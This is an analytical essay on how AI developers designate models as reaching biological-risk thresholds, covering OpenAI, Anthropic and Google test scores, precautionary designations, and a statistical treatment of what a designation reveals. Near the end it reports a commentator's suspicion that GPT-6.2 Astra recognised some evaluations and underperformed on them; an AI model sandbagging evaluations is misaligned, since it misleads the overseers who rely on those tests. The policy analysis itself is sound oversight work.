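GPT-5.6, the next release, came in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, and again two weeks later in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Their safeguards differed, though. Sol and Terra run with additional classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI lists no such classifiers for Luna, and says it adapted the safeguards to each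 model's abilities. So even within one family, readers can't infer a model's exact safeguards from its designation.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with updated versions of Sol and Luna, which it again treated as High, and gave free ChatGPT users a new default model. The High designation started with a specialised agent for paying customers and reached the free chatbot about 13 months later.

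OpenAI published more detail for the GPT-6 family. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on the four tests OpenAI uses for the High threshold, and an appendix dated 22 September adds scores for the two smaller models. The table compares all the scores with OpenAI's indicative thresholds.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
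|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published protocols, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

On these figures, Luna, the cheapest model, and Sol each clear two of the four thresholds, and Sol misses a third by less than a point. Astra clears two on its raw scores and three after OpenAI adjusts for questions that the model could answer but refuses because of its safety training. OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound.

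The adjustment matters most on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions. Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers and its adjusted score to 54, so it would reach the threshold of 48 if it could have correctly answered at least 10 of the 16 questions added by the adjustment. GPT-Rosalind-6 allows a rough check because it has the same weights and refuses less. Infobae reports that it refused 9.4% of the questions, against 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3% without credit for refusals. It therefore seems that Astra could have correctly answered most of the questions it refused. But GPT-Rosalind-6's raw score was still slightly below the 80% threshold, so OpenAI again needed the adjustment, which raised the score to 85%, for the model to reach it.

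### From "treated as" to "meets"

OpenAI's first designation, in July 2025, was a decision to "treat" a launch as High without definitive evidence. The company's wording has since become firmer, though not consistently.

The first firmer wording appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026). In the introduction, OpenAI says the biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". Later, it returns to the earlier wording, saying it is treating the launch as High, as it did with GPT-5.5. The new model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of the six evaluations, so its extra biology training could justify a stronger claim. The exception was virology troubleshooting, and OpenAI had not trained the model specifically in virology. But if the stronger claim is justified, it is odd to describe the two models' status in the same words.

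The GPT-6 Astra card is also inconsistent about whether the designation is confirmed or precautionary. In the summary of its assessment, OpenAI says that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, which would be a confirmed designation. In the detailed assessment, it says that three of four scores exceed the indicative thresholds, that the model should "thus be precautionarily treated as High", and that laboratory trials may yet change the conclusion. That would be a precautionary designation, and it looks like the better guide because it comes with the reasoning.

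By November, the headline finding again used firm wording. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's determination that both models "meet" the High threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also reports that both reach it.

Biological ability had not risen to match. thezvi, a newsletter commentator, reads the card as showing a slight drop on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the harder ones. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no "distinct step change".

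A firmer verdict doesn't require a jump in ability, because earlier models may already have met the threshold, but it does require some reason to trust the evidence more. In September OpenAI was considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra had passed, because they might no longer distinguish between models. If anything, that is a reason to trust the evidence less. The word "meets" in an OpenAI summary is unclear evidence of a confirmed designation, since the company may have become more certain or someone may only have shortened a longer sentence.

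### Anthropic's large and small models

Anthropic has been slower to extend its designation to smaller models. It released every Opus model from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. The mid-sized Sonnet line moved to ASL-3 in September 2025, four months after Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, and Sonnet 4.6 kept that designation the following February.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 under ASL-2, the lower level. It said its testing had found only limited risks of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The decision is reasonably consistent with the company's earlier ones. Although coding is a poor guide to biology, Anthropic presented Haiku 4.5 as roughly equal at coding to Sonnet 4, which was also an ASL-2 model.

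Haiku 4.5 shows that a company can designate its flagship and still clear a smaller model released in the same season, but it is now weaker evidence about small models. OpenAI also left its Instant models undesignated through the winter of 2025–26, up to GPT-5.3 Instant, then designated the next one, GPT-5.5 Instant, within two months. Anthropic has meanwhile moved to newer thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, so looking for the old label is no longer enough to extend the ASL-3 series to its latest models.

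### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI has also released models below the High threshold. In August 2025, the same week it released GPT-5, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It said that neither gpt-oss-120b nor a version of it that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous had reached High.

To make the worsened version, OpenAI's researchers imitated a capable attacker who had downloaded the weights. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and gave it extra training on biology tasks with web browsing. It still scored below o3, which OpenAI had not designated. This test is more demanding than testing a model as released, so "not reached" is a fairly well-supported conclusion about gpt-oss-120b as of that date.

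A model "below o3" also may not be far below the High threshold, because OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of High. A High designation would have been very awkward here, because OpenAI's safeguards for High models (classifiers, account bans, monitoring) stop working once other people run the model on their own computers.

None of the open-weight models in the table carries a designation. Testing found that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold for one, and the other models' developers have not said whether theirs would.

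### Google's withdrawal

Between August and November 2025, Google reached a new conclusion about Deep Think and, separately, rewrote the definition it would apply to later models.

Google says that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report gives no other public explanation. Google doesn't describe the analysis or state whether it applied the definition in force when Google released the model.

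The new definition came with version 3 of Google's framework, in September 2025.

| | CBRN Uplift Level 1 in mid-2025 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Actor helped | Low-resourced | Low to medium resourced |
| Kind of help | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios, which are attack scenarios that Google has worked out in advance |
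| Result | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Focus of the assessment | Mainly what the model can do | More directly, the harm to expect in the real world |

Part of the change makes the level easier to reach, since the definition now includes attackers with moderate resources. The larger change, the use of expected harm, probably makes it harder. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so it depends partly on facts unrelated to the model, such as how often groups attempt attacks. If a model raises a group's chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the model adds 20 expected deaths a year if one such group tries every year, but only one if a group tries every 20 years. The model triples the group's chances in both cases, which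 might well have counted as substantial under the old wording. Under the new wording, a developer could designate the model in the first case and not in the second.

There is a good case for this approach, because a threshold that ignores the number of attackers and whether they could get the materials will designate models that add very little danger. But Google concedes that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is so little history to draw on. The definition also contains no figure for "severe". Outsiders can test whether a model answers virology questions much more easily than they can check an estimate of how often people will attempt mass murder.

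Gemini 3 Pro was the first flagship Google assessed in this way. It stayed below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although its biology scores had not fallen. Google reports statistically significant improvements on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research, including a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning. It found no statistically significant change on SecureBio's virology test. If the alert had depended on these scores alone, Gemini 3 Pro, which triggered no alert in November, would have triggered one in August.

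Google based the Deep Think alert mainly on experts' estimates of substantial uplift in some parts of the process. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, it reports minimal uplift compared with using the web for attackers with low to medium resources, mostly from time saved. Outside testers similarly concluded that in chemistry and biology the model might save time for people with technical training, but gave less-trained people little help and sometimes hindered them.

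Google also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial in which novices worked either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google had not used this kind of evidence before, but the trial tested an older model.

For Deep Think, Google attributes the reversal to evidence, but readers have to take its word for that. For Gemini 3 Pro, the effects of the new evidence and the new definition can't be separated. The expert findings did change, but Google introduces the result with "Under the updated FSF" and calls the revised framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", so by its own account the definition also contributed. Google could have separated the two effects by publishing Gemini 3 Pro's status under the old alert and Deep Think's under the new one.

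Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had. As a precaution, Google kept the safeguards that its biological alert had prompted even after withdrawing the alert, so the withdrawal changed what Google said about its models more than how it protected them.

The framework still has a status for models that Google "cannot rule out being at" the level. Google did not give Gemini 3 Pro this status, and is therefore claiming that it can rule the level out, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Google took the same position on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, reporting that the model had not reached the level.

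### Developers that make no designation

The remaining developers in the table fall outside the system for different reasons. The 2025 framework from xAI, which makes Grok, limits a model's behaviour by requiring it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects. The limit applies to the product with its safeguards on, so a very capable model can pass by refusing.

xAI did publish some evidence about ability. It reported that Grok 4, from July 2025, had beaten human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it added filters for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic or OpenAI might well have designated a model with those results. The missing designation is thus a difference in reporting at least as much as a difference in ability.

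Meta published a framework with risk thresholds in February 2025 but announced no biological status when it released Llama 4 two months later. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released the models in the table without placing them above or below any biological threshold. The lack of a designation is not evidence that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Most of which models?

The simplest fair comparison is between one flagship model from each developer at a given date. Counting every release would give OpenAI far too much weight because it releases so many models. Of the 30 models in the table from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 22 (73%) are designated, and 16 of those are OpenAI's. OpenAI has designated all ten of the models in the table that it has released since May 2026.

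At the start of August 2025, the flagship models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had designations, if Deep Think counts as Google's flagship. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had designations, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had one, so between one and three of the three flagships were designated, depending on whether the newest Claude and Gemini models were.

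Adding xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI gives nine developers. The share whose newest flagship was designated was 3 of 9 in August 2025 and 2 of 9 (22%) at the end of the year. Including more Chinese developers would have lowered the share further. Even if Anthropic and Google both designated their newest flagships in late 2026, at least two of the six added developers would have to do the same for a majority.

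The claim that most frontier models are designated is therefore true of OpenAI's recent models and of Anthropic's large and mid-sized models up to February 2026. It was also true of the three companies' flagships taken together in 2025, but by a margin of one company after Google's withdrawal. It was not true of leading models in general at the end of 2025.

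## Why do precautionary designations spread?

Precautionary designations spread mainly because they shift the burden of proof to the developer. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which stricter safeguards follow if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Under a precautionary rule, the safeguards follow unless the developer can show that the model is below that level. When this becomes harder to show, the developer will designate more models, even if they are no more dangerous.

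### From test scores to a designation

The decision starts with automated proxy tests that are easy to run. A score above one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds means only that the model may have reached High. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as questioning by experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

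The framework describes the "not crossed" outcome only for models that score below the indicative thresholds. A model that scores above them normally gets a designation or more study, although the group uses its judgement and could presumably clear it anyway.

A developer can use proxy tests to rule the danger out only while its model scores poorly on them. As Epoch AI pointed out, low scores are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. Once the scores are high, the developer needs evidence about what people can do with the model, which is much slower and more expensive to get. If 20 novices try a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 novices and no successes, it could still be as high as 3%. Someone then has to decide whether 3% is low enough, and the company may well have released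 another model by the time the trial ends.

Developers also add safety margins, which make a designation more likely. Google includes one to allow for the limits of its tests and attack scenarios. Anthropic says it may apply a higher standard even when it isn't sure the model needs it. OpenAI treats its test scores as a lower bound of what a model can do, because attackers may find better ways to use it than the testers did.

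OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers also contributes to the spread of precautionary designations. Under this scoring, a model that refused every question would score 100%. Refusal training is one of the safeguards for High models, so one designation can help produce the adjusted scores that support the next. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. It could avoid the problem by testing a version that almost never refuses, as its framework recommends and as it did for several of its tests for the Critical threshold.

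The rule covers more models over time because proxy scores can rise even when uplift does not. Suppose five successive models all give a novice the same small uplift, but their scores on a proxy test rise from 25% to 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. A developer with an indicative threshold of 36% and a margin of 4 points would clear the first two models and designate the other three, and probably every model after them. With the same scores, it would have made the same announcements if uplift had doubled with each model.

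However, high scores don't force a developer to designate a model. Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro even though some of its biology scores had risen, because it gave more weight to expert testing and had redefined the level. The rule leads to more designations when a developer's best evidence is the tests that its models now pass.

### What a pass on TroubleshootingBench shows

TroubleshootingBench is a good example because OpenAI designed it to avoid some of the usual weaknesses of such tests. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out 52 protocols that they had used in their laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps so that a model could not simply recall the answer. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, for a total of 156. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the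 model has to identify and correct the mistake.

Twelve independent PhD experts also took the test. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. In a group of 12, that is roughly the third-best score, so a different dozen experts could easily have moved the threshold by several points.

GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, equivalent to about 76 correct answers, compared with 57 at the 36.4% threshold. The margin of error for a test of this length is about 8 points either way, so Astra's lead over the threshold is probably real. GPT-6 Luna scored 38.6%, only three or four questions above the threshold, so its lead is much less certain.

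Because of the margin of error, a developer that wanted to be 95% confident that a model's true score was below the experts' 36.4% would need a measured score of about 30% or less. OpenAI doesn't say that it applies such a safety margin, but it did treat GPT-5.5 Instant as High after the model scored below the experts.

OpenAI says that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and that it is considering retiring the test. The test has mostly stopped separating new models, although Astra answers only about half the questions correctly. All three GPT-6 models pass it, and differences among the strongest models are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, lower than the older GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggested that saturation or noise might be the reason. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by less than one question, but Astra's frequent refusals make the comparison rough.

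A pass is decent evidence that a model can diagnose unfamiliar laboratory problems on paper better than most of the experts who took the test. This matters for the High threshold because OpenAI believes practical know-how and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices. A model that did very badly would probably be little help to a novice whose experiment had failed.

But a pass doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. The questions give the model an expert's precise account of the protocol and the failed result, which a novice may not be able to give. The novice would also have to recognise the model's wrong answers and do the lab work by hand. Most importantly, OpenAI defines High by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and the test doesn't compare novices who have the model with novices who have only those tools. It measures the model's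 skill, so the uplift could be large or close to zero.

Retiring the test would not settle Astra's status either. OpenAI is also considering retiring the tacit knowledge test. If it retired both, Astra would have passed one of the two remaining tests and failed the other. Astra's abilities would be the same, even though the case for a designation would look weaker. OpenAI would still need a positive reason to think that novices gain little from the model before it could rule out High.

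The precautionary rule and the saturated tests are documented. For both GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI bases the precaution on three passed tests but concedes that two of them may be saturated. The claim that saturation has increased the number of designations is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

### Inherited status

OpenAI's new models also tend to inherit their predecessors' designation. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said the company was "continuing to treat" GPT-5.2 as High, as it had the two previous models. OpenAI explained the designation of a coding version of GPT-5.2 with the phrase "Like other recent models".

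Inheriting the designation is a sensible default. A new model is usually at least as capable as the one it replaces, and OpenAI had already argued that small gains could add up to a dangerous level. It would be odd to remove safeguards from a stronger model because the developer had found no new proof of danger. OpenAI also tests each new model, so it doesn't rely on inheritance alone.

Later models can also inherit a mistaken designation. Five months and several models after it designated ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as still "on the cusp" of High and again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. If the agent's designation was premature, some of the later ones probably were too. Readers can't tell from the wording when a model first crossed the threshold.

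A developer may also designate a model to prepare for its successors, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar in biological ability to o3, which OpenAI had not designated, and GPT-5 scored only one percentage point higher than o3 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable. That is a good reason to practise using the safeguards, but readers can learn very little from the designation about how dangerous GPT-5 was.

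Inheritance can also keep models undesignated. Under OpenAI's framework, a model distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) or fine-tuned from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. The starting status of a model family therefore strongly affects the status of later models.

### Reusable safeguards

The first designation takes much more work than later ones. A company has to build classifiers, train reviewers and secure its model weights, but it can reuse much of that work for later designations. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that most deployments might need few new safeguards. When it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, it could apply "the same set of safeguards" it had described for the original versions.

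Suppose the first set of safeguards costs $100 million and extending it to another model costs $5 million. A company that values the protection at $20 million per model would not build the safeguards for a single model, but once it had them, it would happily extend them to the next. (The cost of extension never reaches zero, because classifiers use computing power every time they run.)

The reuse of safeguards is documented, but the idea that it leads to more designations is an inference. Reuse also explains the spread of safeguards better than the spread of designations, because a company can extend safeguards without designating anything. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports that o3 and other models below High already had early versions of the protections. Google also kept its biological safeguards after withdrawing its alert. But because reuse reduces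 the work a designation requires, it removes a reason to resist one when the evidence is unclear.

### Reputation

A designation might help a company's reputation by making the company look responsible or by making its model look powerful.

Some evidence suggests that caution brings praise. Nikki Teran described OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers, and TechRepublic ran the flattering headline *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* when Anthropic added protections to a model that had not been shown to need them. These examples show that the companies received favourable attention, but not that they designated their models to get it.

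The wish to influence future law is a better-documented motive for safety policies in general. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an early supporter of such policies, describes a past hope that companies' voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation. That hope could encourage a company to show that strong safeguards are practical, but whether it would encourage the company to designate any particular model is less clear.

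The evidence that designations are advertising is weaker still. A warning that a chatbot might help someone make a weapon does imply that the chatbot is very capable, and the press reports it that way. But no company has given advertising as a reason, and some of their behaviour doesn't fit that explanation. OpenAI has designated its cheapest models, which brings little prestige, and Google gave up a designation it could have kept. Advertising may have influenced how companies present their designations, but there is little reason to think it has caused many of them.

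### Reasons not to designate

Safeguards can make a model less useful to biologists. The gap between Astra's raw and adjusted scores on TroubleshootingBench implies that it refused, or only partly answered, about 23 of the 156 questions, which were about protocols that scientists had used in their own work. Most biologists probably get fewer refusals, since the test draws on fields such as virology where dual-use concerns are common. But a virologist who doesn't get a full answer to one question in seven may well try another company's model.

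In its 2025 post on biology, OpenAI warned that a model designated High might have a delayed release, fewer users or missing features, "even if it disappoints users". It said it would give the general public high-level explanations but withhold details that might help a novice do harm, and it planned to give vetted institutions fuller access.

Security is also expensive, which gives developers a reason to avoid a designation. Those that want to publish their weights have an even stronger reason, because most of the usual safeguards would no longer work once the weights were public.

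Competition should make all these burdens harder to accept, because a rival without a designation can refuse fewer requests and spend less on security. None of the companies has published figures for the customers it lost, so any estimate of this effect is an inference. Anthropic has limited its own freedom to respond to competition. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the 2026 policy commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

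Designations have spread within OpenAI and Anthropic much more than between companies. This may be because a developer that already has the safeguards gives up little by designating another model. A developer that has none, or that publishes its weights, would have to put all the safeguards in place at once or change how it releases models.

### When is the caution worth it?

The best argument for designating a model on weak evidence is that missing a dangerous model could do far more harm than adding safeguards to a harmless one. OpenAI says it isn't acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

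This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would add a 1% annual chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent half of that loss, they prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year when the model is dangerous. They are therefore worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%, so even a developer that is 90% sure its model is harmless would be right to add them.

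The conclusion depends heavily on the other numbers, though:

- **Attackers may have alternatives.** If nine in ten would simply switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, the saving falls to $100 million. The safeguards are then worth their cost only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50%.
- **Refusals may do harm of their own.** If they delay research on vaccines and treatments worth $500 million a year, the total cost rises to $550 million and the break-even chance to 55%, even if attackers have no alternative.
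- **The response may be much more drastic than a safeguard.** A needless classifier is a nuisance, but a needless ban would deprive people of the whole model.

The defence is also weaker if a developer never revisits the question. A temporary precaution is a small burden partly because the developer can remove it after further study, as Google did when it withdrew Deep Think's designation. If each new model inherits the precaution before anyone has finished studying the last one, the burden continues for as long as the company releases models.

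Even where the argument succeeds, it justifies the safeguards and not the designation. A developer could apply the same safeguards to all its models and still say which ones it considers more dangerous.

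## How much does a designation tell us when most models have it?

If every frontier model had a designation, learning that a particular model had one wouldn't change anyone's opinion of it, though the designations might all be correct and the safeguards that come with them might be worth having. Doctors have a similar problem with a test that comes back positive for most patients, and medical statisticians have standard ways of measuring how informative such a test is.

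### Measuring what a designation is worth

Call a model dangerous if, with its safeguards off, it could give a beginner the kind of help the thresholds describe. A designation is then like a positive test result, and its value depends on three rates:

- The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of dangerous models that have a designation.
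- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless models that have one.

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. If 75% of dangerous models have a designation and 12.5% of harmless ones do, the ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 means designations are equally common in both groups and therefore useless for telling them apart. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* points out that the ratio doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so people can compare tests used on different populations.

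To find out how likely a designated model is to be dangerous, a reader combines the ratio with the base rate:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\qquad\qquad \text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\text{LR}$$

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The second formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, which *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) calls a cornerstone of interpreting diagnostic tests.

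This likelihood ratio covers only positive results. Mutual information covers both results. It is the average amount by which a reader's uncertainty about danger falls on learning whether a model has a designation. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, gives the formulas, which for a yes-or-no question are:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

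$$I(D;R)=H(D)-H(D\mid R)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. $H(D)$ is the uncertainty about danger before the reader sees $R$, and $H(D\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards.

Bits don't measure what is at stake. Benish notes that the death of a patient who had an even chance of survival carries the same information as a coin landing heads. A designation that provides very few bits might still be worth having if a mistake would be terrible.

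### Three invented cases

The three cases below are illustrations, each with 20 models and made-up numbers. Nobody can calculate these figures for the real designations because there is no list of which real models are dangerous.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Designated models | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Models that are both | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 100% | 100% |
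| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.14 | 2 |
| Share of designated models that are dangerous | 60% | 22% | 89% |
| Share of undesignated models that are dangerous | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mutual information | 0.21 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.27 bits |

In Case A, the odds that a model is dangerous start at 4 to 16, or 0.25. A designation multiplies the odds by 6, to 1.5, which is a 60% chance. Before we know which models are designated, the uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is 0.72 bits. Afterward, it is 0.97 bits for each of the five designated models, because 60% is close to a coin toss, and 0.35 bits for each of the other 15. The weighted average is 0.51 bits, so the designation removes about 0.21 bits of uncertainty. A perfect designation would remove all 0.72.

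In Case B, a designation raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 22%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* roughly classifies a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 as meaning a minimal increase, and a ratio between 5 and 10 as meaning a moderate one. A doctor would probably not use a test as weak as the designation in Case B.

Case C has the highest mutual information even though its likelihood ratio is only 2. About 0.23 of its 0.27 bits come from the two models without a designation. A reader would have given each of them an 80% chance of being dangerous, and now knows that neither is.

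### Inflation or a real rise in danger

Cases B and C have the same designation rate, 18 models in 20. The rate follows from the other three:

$$\text{designation rate}=\text{base rate}\times\text{TPR}+(1-\text{base rate})\times\text{FPR}$$

For Case B this is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9, and for Case C it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Counting designations gives only the 0.9, which many combinations of the other three numbers produce.

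Suppose Case A describes one year and either Case B or Case C describes the next. Designations rise from 5 to 18 either way. In Case B, the number of dangerous models hasn't changed, so the rise is designation inflation. In Case C, that number has quadrupled, so the rise is mostly justified. The news coverage could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, people need evidence of danger that is independent of the designations, such as trials with human participants.

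The choice of baseline makes this harder, because the same 20 models could be Case B under one baseline and Case C under another. Perhaps 16 of them would help a beginner much more than the tools of 2021, but only 4 would help much more than the free chatbots people already have. OpenAI's definition uses the 2021 baseline, so a company could apply it accurately while a government concerned with the risk added by one more release sees inflation.

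Inflation can also have benefits. Developers missed one dangerous model in Case A and none in Case B. If designations trigger cheap safeguards, Case B may well be the better policy, even though a reader learns roughly a sixth as much from a designation there.

### What a missing designation means

In Case B, a missing designation is much more informative than a designation. It lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to zero, which provides about 0.32 bits of information. Learning that a model has a designation provides about 0.002 bits.

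But this is only true if a missing designation means that the developer tested the model and ruled out the threshold. Suppose 20 models from developers that never assess their models join the 20 in Case B, and 4 of the new models are dangerous. Of the 22 models without a designation, 4 (18%) are now dangerous, compared with 4 of the 18 (22%) with one. Both rates are close to the base rate, which is still 20%, so a reader learns almost nothing from whether a model has a designation, and the mutual information falls from 0.034 bits to 0.002. A reader who can tell the two cleared models from the 20 unassessed ones still knows that the cleared models are harmless.

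A model may lack a designation because its developer tested it and ruled one out, as OpenAI did with High for gpt-oss-120b, or because its developer made no statement about a biological threshold, as with DeepSeek-V3.2. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), an independent set of tests, found that most models exceeded its threshold for access to dual-use biological knowledge. Only Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had designations by then. Access to such knowledge doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the lack of a designation did not show that a model would stay below that test's threshold.

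A model may also lack a designation because its developer has no threshold for the risk in question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cybersecurity, where testers had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had designated High for cyberattacks, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 but had no designation, because Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks. With ten attempts each, the gap could be partly luck, but Mythos Preview was probably the stronger model despite having no designation.

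### Four things a reader may want to learn

People might use a designation to learn whether a model is dangerous, whether it is more dangerous than another model, whether the frontier has moved, or which safeguards are in force. When most models have the designation, it is still useful mainly for learning about safeguards, and only to a limited extent.

How likely a designated model is to be dangerous depends mostly on the base rate. In Case C, a designated model is probably dangerous, but a reader who knew the base rate would have thought so anyway. A precautionary designation is even weaker evidence.

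Even the developer may be unsure what meeting the threshold would involve. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7: "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". In the same card, Anthropic acknowledges that "many models already" meet the wording of CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons, if it is read literally, but says that this reading doesn't match the risks the policy is about.

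A designation can help show whether one model is worse than another only if one has it and the other doesn't. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If 5 of the models have a designation, 75 pairs include one model with it and one without. If 18 have it, only 36 pairs do.

Rarer designations are more useful for comparing models. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the High threshold in biology, so that designation doesn't distinguish them. But according to the passages thezvi quotes, only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so a reader can see which of the two OpenAI considers more capable in that area. Developers can also describe the difference between models directly. Anthropic treats both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, but a reader learns far more from its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which says that the model differed only modestly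 from Mythos 5.1 in its chemical and biological evaluations.

The first designations were news because no earlier model had one. Once new flagships routinely get the same designation, it no longer shows whether the frontier has moved, because it stays the same when their abilities change. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's High designation is compatible with either a large improvement in biology or none, and the evidence is mixed. SecureBio and OpenAI found no clear jump, but thezvi reports that another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some tests and underperformed on them.

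A fairly large change can also stay within one level. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Claude for research tasks. Graders estimated that the reports produced with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for those produced with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that neither model had reached CB-2. thezvi agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what number would have changed it.

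A designation is still a decent sign that a model has extra safeguards, because the companies' frameworks require them whether 5 models have a designation or 18. But it is a poor guide to what those safeguards are. Anthropic's card says Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological safeguards that the company first applied to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, but describes its protections as those of Claude Opus 5. A reader therefore has to look up the earlier models to learn what the safeguards are.

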